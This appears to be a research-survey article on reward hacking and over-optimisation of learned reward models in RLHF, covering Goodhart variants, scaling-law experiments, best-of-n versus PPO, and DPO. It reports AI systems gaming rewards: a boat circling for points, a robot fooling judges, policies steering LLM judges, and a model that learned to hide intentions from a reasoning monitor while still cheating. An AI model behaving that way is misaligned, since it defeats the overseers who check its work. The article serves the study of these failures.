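| Samples | KL divergence, nats | True reward | Past the peak? | Worse than the starting model? |
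|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 25 | 2.3 | 1.00 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.61 | Yes | No |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | −0.23 | Yes | Yes |

At 1,000 samples, the policy has lost more than a third of its best gain. Gao and colleagues would call this over-optimised, but it is not hacking under Laidlaw's definition. Skalse's definition applies to the pair of rewards, not to individual policies, so the result is the same in every row. The pair is hackable because going from 25 samples to 1,000 raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

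The verdicts differ over a wide range. On the best-of-n curve, the true reward returns to its starting level at twice the peak's distance d, which is four times its KL divergence. In the table, that takes about 22,000 samples. On the reinforcement learning curve, the true reward returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

A proxy and true reward are hackable in Skalse's sense whenever true reward falls from a peak, or falls below that of a reference policy that the proxy scores lower. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) accordingly describes Laidlaw's definition as less strict than Skalse's. Laidlaw's definition suits a developer deciding whether to release the optimised policy or keep the starting model, but it depends heavily on the reference. If the starting model is weak, a policy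 may beat it and still be much worse than an earlier checkpoint of the same run. The peak is a more useful criterion for deciding when to stop training, but it depends on how the policy is optimised. A different algorithm using the same reward model may reach a higher peak.

### Is over-optimisation a kind of overfitting?

Researchers disagree about how overfitting and over-optimisation are related. Gao and colleagues count overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, as do El-Mhamdi and Hoang. On this view, the training score is a proxy like any other.

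Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on RLHF, instead distinguishes sharply between overfitting and over-optimisation. With overfitting, the training score and the held-out score still measure the same task. An over-optimised policy has improved at earning proxy reward, even on held-out prompts, but the proxy no longer tracks what users want. Over-optimisation therefore "isn't a generalization problem, but a measurement/metric problem". Yet the same lecture lists overfitting of the reward model among the causes of over-optimisation.

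Lambert is right about the policy, since training it on more prompts will not fix a faulty score. But the reward model is also learned, and its faults can be failures to generalise. In the gold-reward experiments, they almost certainly are. The gold model's labels are correct by the experiment's own standard, so the proxy goes wrong only because it had too few examples, was too small, or had to score responses unlike those it was trained on. More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, which would be hard to explain if the problem were simply a wrong measure.

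An Anthropic experiment that Lambert describes is also evidence against a sharp line. The researchers split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against the first model and scored it with both. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. Both models had learned from the same kind of judges, so a bias shared by those judges would have raised both scores. Much of the divergence must therefore have come from what each model learned from its own half of the data, or from chance differences in training.

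Over-optimisation is different from overfitting. A held-out set of comparisons reveals overfitting, but a reward model can pass every held-out test and still fail on the different kind of responses that an optimised policy produces. This is a failure to generalise to a new source of examples. It is not purely a problem of measurement, because more or better-placed data could help.

### A boat, a hand and mistaken judges

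One of the best-known examples of reward hacking did not involve a learned reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise the score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way.

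Overfitting cannot explain this, because the reward had no training sample to overfit; it was misspecified. DeepMind (2020) explains that rewarding the targets made going in circles the optimal policy. Whether the agent was also over-optimised depends on whether it had finished more races earlier in training, and OpenAI's account describes only the final behaviour. Laidlaw (2025) opens *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* with the boat as a case that everyone recognises. By his definition, the agent was plainly hacking when compared with human players, who mostly try to finish. It might not have been when compared with an untrained agent that steers at random and never finishes, since it did no worse at racing than that agent.

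OpenAI suggested that a little human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Six months later, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reported that human feedback could fail too. In this early form of RLHF, people compared short video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to have a grip.

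Here the reward model correctly matched the evaluators' judgements, because they had approved of the clips, but those judgements did not match what the researchers intended. More comparisons would have reinforced the mistake, as would labels on the new policy's behaviour, which the system was already collecting during training. The researchers corrected the judgements by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see.

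*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes another failure from the same project that looks similar but needed the opposite remedy. After people stopped giving feedback early in training, the agent went on exploring, and the reward model had to score situations that nobody had judged. In the video game Pong, the agent learned to keep hitting the ball back and forth instead of winning or losing a point. The evaluators had not been fooled, and a few judgements of these rallies would probably have corrected the reward model.

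If judges could not check facts and always preferred the more confident of two answers, a reward model with unlimited data from them would predict their choices perfectly on every response that any policy could write. It would have neither overfitted nor extrapolated beyond its data. An experiment that used the judges' preferences as the gold reward would find no over-optimisation at any distance from the initial policy, because the proxy and gold rewards would be identical.

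At first, users might see the answers improve as the policy dropped needless hedges. Later it would state guesses as facts, and the answers would get worse. Relative to what the designers wanted, the policy would be over-optimised from the point where this decline began. Stopping training there would limit the damage. To continue safely, the developers would need judges who could check the facts.

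## Why selecting for a high score selects its errors

Gao and colleagues published the answers that best-of-n sampling chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a small reward model as the proxy. The choice from 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The choice from 100 samples was a sentence about a tornado, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34. A larger pool contains more good answers but also more answers that the reward model overrates, and either kind can get the top score. Results for a single question are erratic, though. The choice from 30,000 samples was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than "A sponge".

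In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can stop it from tracking the goal. These often occur together. In the regressional type, selection favours random error as well as quality. In the extremal type, selection reaches cases unlike those where the measure tracked the goal. In the causal type, someone changes the measure, or one of its causes, in a way that does not advance the goal. In the adversarial type, another agent exploits the measure for its own ends.

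### Regressional: quality plus noise

The simplest model treats the score $S$ of a response as its true value $T$ plus an independent error $E$, with no pattern in the errors from one response to the next. Each response's error is fixed, because a reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so scoring it repeatedly would not average the error out.

Let $T$ be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $E$ be normal with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. A response with score $s$ and true value $t$ must have an error of $s-t$, so the likelihood of each possible $t$ is proportional to

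$$e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}\, e^{-(s-t)^2/2\tau^2}.$$

As a function of $t$ this is another normal curve, and its mean lies at its peak, where $t/\sigma^2 = (s-t)/\tau^2$. Solving for $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S=s] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\, s.$$

If the means are not zero, the same fraction applies to the score's distance from its average.

With both variances equal to 1, the fraction is one half. A score of 4 predicts a true value of 2, and the other 2 points are error. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The scores here have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so in best-of-n sampling, the highest-scoring of 100 responses scores about 3.5 on average but has a true value of only about 1.8.

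| Samples | Score of the chosen response | Its true value | True value under a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The score of the selected sample overstates its true value, and the gap grows with every extra sample. But extra samples never lower the true value on average, because some fraction of a high score reflects true value however noisy the score is. If the error had nine times the variance of the true value, that fraction would be a tenth, and further selection would still help a little.

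*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* uses the same model to relate a reward model's accuracy to the reward lost in optimisation. When true value and error have equal variances, the score ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. At 90% accuracy, about nine tenths of a high score is true value, compared with about a tenth at 60% accuracy.

The independence assumption is not essential. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops it and finds that, for normal variables with more variance in the true reward than in the error, optimising the proxy still raises the true reward, even though the correlation between the two weakens among the top scores. When the true reward and the proxy are jointly normal, the expected true reward changes at a constant rate as the proxy increases. If the two are positively correlated at the start, further optimisation therefore cannot cause the expected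 true reward to decline.

Gao and colleagues did observe declines. They concluded that their reward models either had errors with a different distribution or had another of the four problems. Heavy-tailed error is one possible explanation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the error has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal correlate negatively among the top scores.

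Regressional error looks like the easiest of the four types to beat, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), which advises, "just use Bayes!" In the normal model, this means multiplying each score by the fraction above. This makes the scores accurate on average, but if every score shrinks by the same fraction, the ranking and the choice stay the same. The correction improves the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. If true values have a variance of 1, a response that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 is worth 1.5 on average, while a response that scores 4 with an error variance of 3 is worth only 1.

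### Extremal: beyond the range of the examples

Suppose an answer $L$ hundred words long has quality $4L - L^2$, which peaks at 200 words, and every answer in the training comparisons has between 50 and 150 words. Suppose also that the reward model can only model quality as a straight line in length. The best fit over that range is roughly $0.92 + 2L$.

| Words | In the training range? | Learned score | True quality |
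|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Yes | 1.92 | 1.75 |
| 100 | Yes | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| 150 | Yes | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| 200 | No | 4.92 | 4.00 |
| 400 | No | 8.92 | 0.00 |

Within the training range, the line is off by at most 0.17. It ranks every pair correctly because longer answers are better there. A held-out test on answers of similar length would therefore show perfect accuracy. A policy optimised for the score would keep making its answers longer. Quality would improve up to 200 words, then decline, reaching zero at 400.

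Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency and associate it with underfitting, in which a model is too simple for the relationship it should learn. The reward model in the example has this fault, which is the opposite of memorising its comparisons. A more flexible reward model might detect the slight curve in the data, but the data would not determine how the curve continues.

They distinguish this from a change of regime, in which the relationship changes outside the observed range. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. A similar change would occur if a chatbot's app cut off every answer at 300 words. Even a perfect formula for the quality of shorter answers would not predict that longer ones lose their endings.

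Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example of the extremal type, and mention that policies in other InstructGPT experiments wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They think extremal errors explain most of the decline in gold reward, which the coefficient β describes in their formulas. β was smaller for larger reward models, which they take as a sign that these models are more robust. This is a plausible reading of the curves, but fitting a curve to the gold reward does not separate one type of error from another.

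### Causal: a sign of quality that does not produce it

Length can also mislead within the training range. Suppose each relevant fact in an answer adds one point of quality and takes 20 words to state, and nothing else affects length. Length then predicts quality perfectly, and a reward model could learn to give one point for every 20 words. A policy that adds 100 words of padding raises its score by five points without improving the answer. In the extremal example, by contrast, making a short answer longer did improve it.

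The optimisation method matters here because best-of-n sampling only chooses among the starting model's answers. If those answers are long because they contain many facts, choosing the longest also chooses the most informative, and the reward model's mistake does no harm. Reinforcement learning can change how the policy writes, so that answers get longer without containing more facts. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore use the causal type only for interventions, and class mistakes about causes that only affect selection as regressional or extremal. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, and expect causal errors to behave like regressional ones in their experiments, with the score rising faster than quality.

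An intervention can act at different points. Drilling pupils in general test technique raises their marks on two tests, but afterwards the mark on one is a poorer guide to the mark on the other. Manheim and Garrabrant's starkest example is a teacher who changes the grades, which doesn't improve learning.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a working system that improved its prompts automatically, using a language model as judge. One change to a prompt raised the pass rate for the quality of the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary. Good explanations may well use those terms, but adding them did not change the system's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual job.

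### Adversarial: working on the grader

The adversarial type involves a second agent with its own goals. The usual illustration is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

Manheim and Garrabrant also give a model in which the agent needs no bounty. An official scores each state of affairs by its true value plus an error $X$, and keeps only the states with high scores. An agent who knows this favours states in which its own goal, multiplied by $X$, is large. When $X$ averages zero, the agent gains nothing across all states, because it gets what it wants where $X$ is positive and the reverse where $X$ is negative. But most of the states the official keeps have a positive $X$, so the official's selection serves the agent's goal.

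A policy would be adversarial in this sense if it wrote its answers to influence the grader, for instance by telling a language-model judge to award full marks. Wang and colleagues cite attacks in which inserted text steered such judges towards the attacker's choice, but they point out that a human-designed attack on a judge is not evidence that a policy in training would model its judge.

Ordinary training can find a grader's weaknesses even if the policy has no model of the grader, but trial and error only finds the weaknesses the policy happens to run into. A policy that could predict its grader might go straight to a weakness that had never come up in testing. In 2022 Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. More recent models reason about their graders. In one coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization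 and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found visible hacking only in models that also showed a measurable ability to model the evaluator.

### When the reward leaves something out

The examples so far concern a feature that the reward overvalues. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to a feature that the reward omits. In its main example, a recommendation system affects four things its designer values equally: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy, which we can take to be their sum.

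Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of them can fall below zero. The total value is 16 and the proxy is 2. As the system increases revenue and engagement at the expense of the other two, the total rises, reaching 20 when all four equal 5. The system continues, because the proxy is only 10 and can go higher. It stops when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The proxy has then reached its maximum of 14.1, and the total value is also 14.1, down from 16 at the start.

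Maximising the proxy provably drives the features it omits to their minimum. If diversity were still above its minimum, the system could raise the proxy further by reducing diversity slightly and using the freed attention to increase revenue. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the designer's loss can be arbitrarily large. The argument rests on six premises, and an objection to each can be drawn from the paper's own conditions and proposed fixes.

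The result requires that the proxy leave out at least one thing the designer values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that nobody can list everything people care about. But a learned reward model scores whole responses, and it may respond weakly even to qualities that nobody listed. Even a small weight on those qualities can be enough to avoid a net loss. If the proxy in the example gave diversity and well-being a fifth of the weight of the other two, full optimisation would end at a total of 16.6, slightly above the starting point.

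Resources must also be limited, so that more of one thing eventually means less of another. Attention is clearly limited, but the trade-off is less certain for a single chatbot answer. An answer of fixed length must lose some detail to make room for compliments, but correcting its spelling doesn't make it less accurate. Where two qualities do not trade off, optimising the reward creates no pressure to reduce the one it omits.

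The theorems assume that the system raises the proxy to its maximum, or without limit if it has none. Real training runs stop sooner. In the example, stopping at the right moment would have raised the total from 16 to 20. The theorems do not predict when that moment comes, and watching the proxy does not reveal it.

The loss can be unlimited only if extreme trade-offs are bad. Formally, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. Diminishing returns are the usual reason this holds, and the argument would fail if returns never diminished. Suppose the designer values the sum of revenue and diversity, and the limit also applies to their sum. The system could then trade any amount of one for the other without changing the total. Diminishing returns are common enough that the premise is reasonable in most cases.

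The omitted quantity must also be able to fall far enough. If it cannot fall below zero, the recommendation system loses less than 2 points relative to the start. Tone can get only so bad when a policy neglects it, but safety may fall much further.

Finally, the argument requires the proxy to stay fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer can guarantee improvement by basing the proxy at each step on the quantities that currently matter most and updating it before the balance shifts. This works only if the system moves slowly compared with the designer's reactions and does not waste resources. A wasteful system might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the safest choice would be to switch it off at once. They also prove that combining regular updates with a system that leaves every unmentioned quantity unchanged leads to the best possible outcome,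 though they acknowledge that such a system is hard to build.

Together, the premises describe a designer who writes an incomplete objective and lets a powerful optimiser run on it indefinitely. A company that trains a reward model on new comparisons every few weeks is in a better position. The argument applies to such a company most directly between updates and for qualities that its labellers cannot see.

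### A small average error and a large loss

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on responses like those in its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al.) shows that even when this error is low, the policy that is optimal for the learned reward can perform poorly under the true reward.

A single wrongly scored response can make optimisation fail. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that the best ordinary response is worth 0.9. One worthless response, which makes up one in 10,000 responses in the training distribution, gets a score of 1. The reward model scores everything else perfectly, so its average error is 0.0001. A random test of 1,000 responses would miss the bad one about 90% of the time. Yet the policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the bad response, so it earns a true reward of 0 instead of 0.9. If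 the bad response were a hundred times rarer, the average error would be a hundred times smaller, but the policy would lose just as much reward.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that includes the missing factor. For a policy $\pi$ and a training distribution $\pi_{\text{train}}$ over the same prompts,

$$|\text{average score} - \text{average true reward}| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]} \times \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\text{error}^2]}.$$

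The first square root, the coverage coefficient, grows as the policy concentrates on responses that were rare in the reward model's training distribution. The second is the reward model's typical error on that distribution. In the example, the policy makes the bad response 10,000 times more likely, so the coverage coefficient is the square root of 10,000, or 100. The typical error is 0.01. Their product is 1, which is exactly how much the score overstates the response's value.

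*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about how much reward is lost by optimising a learned reward. If all rewards lie within a fixed range, the error term is bounded, but the coverage term can be arbitrarily large. The choice of which responses to label can therefore matter as much as the accuracy on the labelled ones.

A policy would have to find the bad response before it could exploit it. Best-of-n sampling would find it 63% of the time with 10,000 samples, but only once in a thousand prompts with 10 samples. Wahi's example with five possible outputs shows the effect building up gradually.

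| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The average size of the error is only about 0.05, because the proxy is nearly right about the three common outputs. Best-of-n sampling at first moves probability from a to b and c, raising the average true reward from 0.31 with one sample to 0.68 with eight. As n increases further, it comes to select mostly the rare outputs. With 100 samples, the true reward is 0.29 and the proxy score is 0.95. With 1,000 samples, it almost always selects e, and the true reward is 0.10.

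The serious errors in these examples are on rare responses, but Wahi shows that an error on a common one can be worse. In a second version, the proxy scores the worthless output *a* at 0.90. Since *a* makes up half of the model's outputs, optimisation makes the results worse from the start. The average error would reveal this fault immediately.

### The proxy compression hypothesis

Wang and colleagues propose a single explanation for all these failures in their April 2026 survey, the proxy compression hypothesis. People care about many features of a response, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator compresses these features into a score, and so gives the same score to behaviours that differ in important ways. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may both receive full marks. Optimisation amplifies the problem by pushing the policy towards whichever behaviour reaches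 a given score most easily. The policy and the evaluator also adapt to each other as developers repair the evaluator and train again, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this often stabilises the evaluator's blind spots instead of removing them.

Amplification has the most evidence. Gao and colleagues measured it with learned rewards, and *SpecBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in coding agents that worked on a task for many steps. The gap between success on the proxy task and on the real one grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Both results fit the hypothesis, but they fit the older accounts of Goodhart's law equally well, since those also predict that more optimisation exposes more errors.

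The evidence on co-adaptation is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning, and the model learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat. They also cite work in which repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slowed over-optimisation, although each round helped less than the one before. In that case, retraining did remove some of the reward model's blind spots.

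Compression is the most distinctive part of the hypothesis and has the least direct support. As Wahi objects, a single score can preserve everything a task requires. In the survey's notation, the true reward is also a single number computed from many features, so it can give different behaviours the same score. This is harmless if the behaviours are equally good. A score causes harm when it rates better and worse behaviours equally or ranks them wrongly, and a detailed evaluator can make both errors.

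The survey also goes too far in calling the eventual decline in quality "a structural guarantee" of optimising compressed objectives. If a proxy equals the true reward plus a positive constant, it overstates the reward of every response, but optimising it also optimises the true reward. Wang and colleagues cite Khalaf and others' analysis of best-of-n and related methods as showing that, for a broad class of methods, quality inevitably rises and then falls. Wahi reads the same analysis as allowing four patterns, including steady improvement, depending on the conditions.

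The survey gathers earlier experiments under these headings but does not test the hypothesis itself. A direct test would vary how much information the evaluator discards while keeping its accuracy on ordinary responses the same, and compare how soon the true reward declined under equal optimisation. This would need a measure of compression, which the survey does not provide.

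## How far measured and intended reward diverge in experiments

Developers cannot tell from theory alone how far they can optimise a policy against a particular reward model before its outputs get worse. The most direct way to find out is to optimise policies to different degrees and have people judge the results. Stiennon and colleagues did this in 2020 with summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a series of policies against an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, using progressively weaker KL penalties. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written.

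Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher predicted scores went with worse summaries. The project's final policies were 14 and 18 nats from their starting models, while one of the over-optimised policies was at about 250. In most of the published examples from that policy, someone acts "stubbornly", often "postponees" something, harms some kind of progress, and ends by begging for help. The summary of a post about a password left on a work computer began "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons". The summaries still gave the rough gist of each post.

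The begging may come from a small fault that the team found separately. They added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters are not asking for advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the altered summary higher about 66% of the time, and one with 6.7 billion parameters did so about 25% of the time. In a set of ordinary comparisons, such a fault would lower the smaller model's accuracy only slightly, but a policy can exploit it in every summary.

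Even summaries from the project's final policies were harder to judge than those from the starting models. The larger reward model agreed with labellers on 70% of pairs of summaries from a model trained only by imitation, but on 62% of pairs from a policy trained with RLHF. Agreement among the labellers also fell, from 71% to 60%, so the paired summaries were probably closer in quality, which would explain part of the reward model's drop.

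Over-optimisation also occurred with a score that was not learned. The team used best-of-n sampling, with up to 2,048 samples, to optimise ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under any of the reward models.

### Replacing the judges with a gold reward

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter gold model described earlier in place of people so that they could measure the pattern at enough points to fit a curve. From the model's 100,000 synthetic comparisons, they used up to 90,000 to train the proxies and held out 10,000 to measure the proxies' loss. They also trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, but excluded both because these proxies did little better than chance and did not fit the trend.

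Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and some used one with 6 billion. Both had first been trained for two epochs to imitate the contractors' answers. The team then optimised them with best-of-n sampling or with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The team shifted the scores so that the starting model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

In both kinds of optimisation the gold reward rose, peaked and fell while the proxy reward went on rising. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The square root is a natural choice because a small shift in a policy's probabilities, of size $\varepsilon$, changes the average reward in proportion to $\varepsilon$ but the KL divergence in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Early gains should therefore be roughly proportional to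 $d$. The curves that fitted best were the two introduced earlier:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, with separate values for each method, and β is not the weight of a KL penalty. Setting the slope to zero locates each peak. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which reaches zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. For reinforcement learning it is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which reaches zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Putting these distances back into the formulas gives the height of each peak. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but under the paper's own formula that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

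The example coefficients in the table are invented for illustration.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Example coefficients | α = 1, β = 0.2 | α = 1, β = 0.4 |
| Example peak, distance | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Example peak, KL divergence | 6.25 nats | 20 nats |
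| Example peak, gold reward | 1.25 | 1.8 |

The example best-of-n peak of 6.25 nats corresponds to roughly 1,400 samples under the earlier formula for best-of-n divergence. The peak's position is sensitive to β. A better reward model that cut β by an eighth would move the best-of-n peak to 8.2 nats, or about 9,500 samples. The same cut in the reinforcement learning example would raise the KL divergence at the peak from 20 nats to 41. A developer would need precise estimates of both coefficients to predict when to stop a run.

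### A prediction made in advance

Flexible formulas can fit almost any curve after the fact. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. They then drew 60,000 samples, or 10 nats, and compared the gold reward with the curve they had already fitted. The prediction was accurate, but it extrapolated less far than the number of samples suggests, since $d$ increased only from 2.4 to 3.2, about 30%.

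The team tested the reinforcement learning formula less strictly. They fitted it to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest, but they had chosen its form after seeing complete runs. The formula must also be wrong near the starting model, where its slope is infinite. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ would correct this, but the new curve extrapolated substantially worse. A power of $d$ would also work, but it requires a third coefficient, and its best fits were close to the logarithm.

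No formula fit the proxy reward as well as the gold reward. The proxy reward rose roughly linearly with the distance $d$, but extrapolations repeatedly underestimated it at large distances. Its steady rise also did not indicate where the gold reward peaked.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the measurement with a much larger gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a new law from theory, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. It held for best-of-n sampling and for tilting the policy towards high-scoring responses. They liken optimising a reward to choosing among independent draws from a normal distribution using noisy comparisons. Since a different formula can fit this kind of data so closely, the 2022 equations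 are better read as good summaries of the curves than as laws like those of physics.

### Larger reward models and larger policies

To measure the effect of reward-model size, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same α fit every reward-model size, while β fell as size increased. Larger reward models therefore kept the gold reward rising for longer without making the early gains much steeper. The benefit of more comparisons, described earlier, was less regular.

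In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao et al. expected a larger policy to exploit a given reward model faster. They optimised a 6-billion-parameter policy and a smaller one against a proxy with 12 million parameters, and measured intended reward with a separate "gold" reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. A proxy with 3 billion parameters gave similar results. One explanation they offer is that a larger model starts out imitating the contractors' demonstrations better, and reinforcement learning then reweights its answers in much the same way as a smaller model's.

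Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on hand-written proxy rewards, varying the size of the agents' networks, the precision of their actions, the noise in their observations and the length of their training. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In some cases, once an agent passed a threshold of capability, its behaviour changed in kind and its true reward dropped sharply.

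The smooth curves that Gao and colleagues found for language models are compatible with the threshold that Pan and colleagues found in their environments. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of policy, a factor of five apart, and both began as competent imitators of human answers. Both may have been able to find the same exploits. An agent that learns a new manoeuvre can suddenly become able to use an exploit that was previously out of reach. The smooth curves therefore give little assurance about much more capable policies, and a developer who fitted a curve to weaker agents in Pan and colleagues' environments could have missed the threshold.

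### Why the two methods need different scales

At the same KL divergence, best-of-n sampling raised the gold reward more than reinforcement learning did, but also over-optimised more. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, whereas in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Much of a policy's movement away from the starting model may have nothing to do with the reward. Suppose the starting model opens half its replies with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and the reward model scores both alike. A policy that drifts into always writing "Sure" has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the starting model, but its reward is unchanged. Conversely, a rare but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is useful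 for tracking optimisation within one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling look much more alike when the gold reward is plotted against the proxy reward. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy reward for the same gain in gold reward, then reached a higher gold peak. Human judgements collected by Stiennon and colleagues also show the similarity between the methods. When a PPO policy and a best-of-n policy had the same average proxy reward, labellers rated their summaries about equally, although the PPO policy was further from the starting model.

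### What the gold reward leaves out

The gold reward hides any gap between labellers' choices and designers' intentions, and it gives more consistent labels than people do. Gao and colleagues tried sampling labels according to the gold model's confidence, which would have been closer to human labelling, but the results were noisier, so they returned to labels that always favoured the higher score.

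Part of the measured fall in gold reward could be the gold model's own error. The gold model was also trained on ordinary responses, so its scores for the strange outputs of a heavily optimised policy are extrapolations. The 2020 summaries avoid this problem because people judged them, and their quality still rose and then fell as optimisation increased. However, they come from a single reward model and one task, so they support the general shape of the curve but not its coefficients.

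The coefficients also do not predict how soon intended reward will peak in a new project. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that learned only to predict an expert model's numerical scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of reinforcement learning in every round, even though the researchers kept updating the proxy.

### Direct preference training

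*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether over-optimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model to exploit and generates no new responses during training. The study applied DPO and two related methods to 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. It trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with seven strengths of KL penalty. In place of a gold reward, it used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human ones for 256 held-out posts.

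With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the model moved further from its starting point. When the penalty was weak, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and worsened over the rest of the first epoch. Every comparison in a first epoch is new to the model, so memorisation through repeated passes cannot explain this decline. The usual training statistics did not predict it either. For DPO, how accurately a model ranked preferred summaries above rejected ones had little or no correlation with the quality of the summaries it wrote.

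The three methods differ in how hard they push the scores of two responses apart. DPO treats the logarithm of how much more probable a response has become, multiplied by the penalty weight, as that response's score. If $x$ is the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, the losses are

$$\text{DPO: } -\log\sigma(x), \qquad \text{IPO: } (x-1)^2, \qquad \text{SLiC: } \max(0,\,1-x).$$

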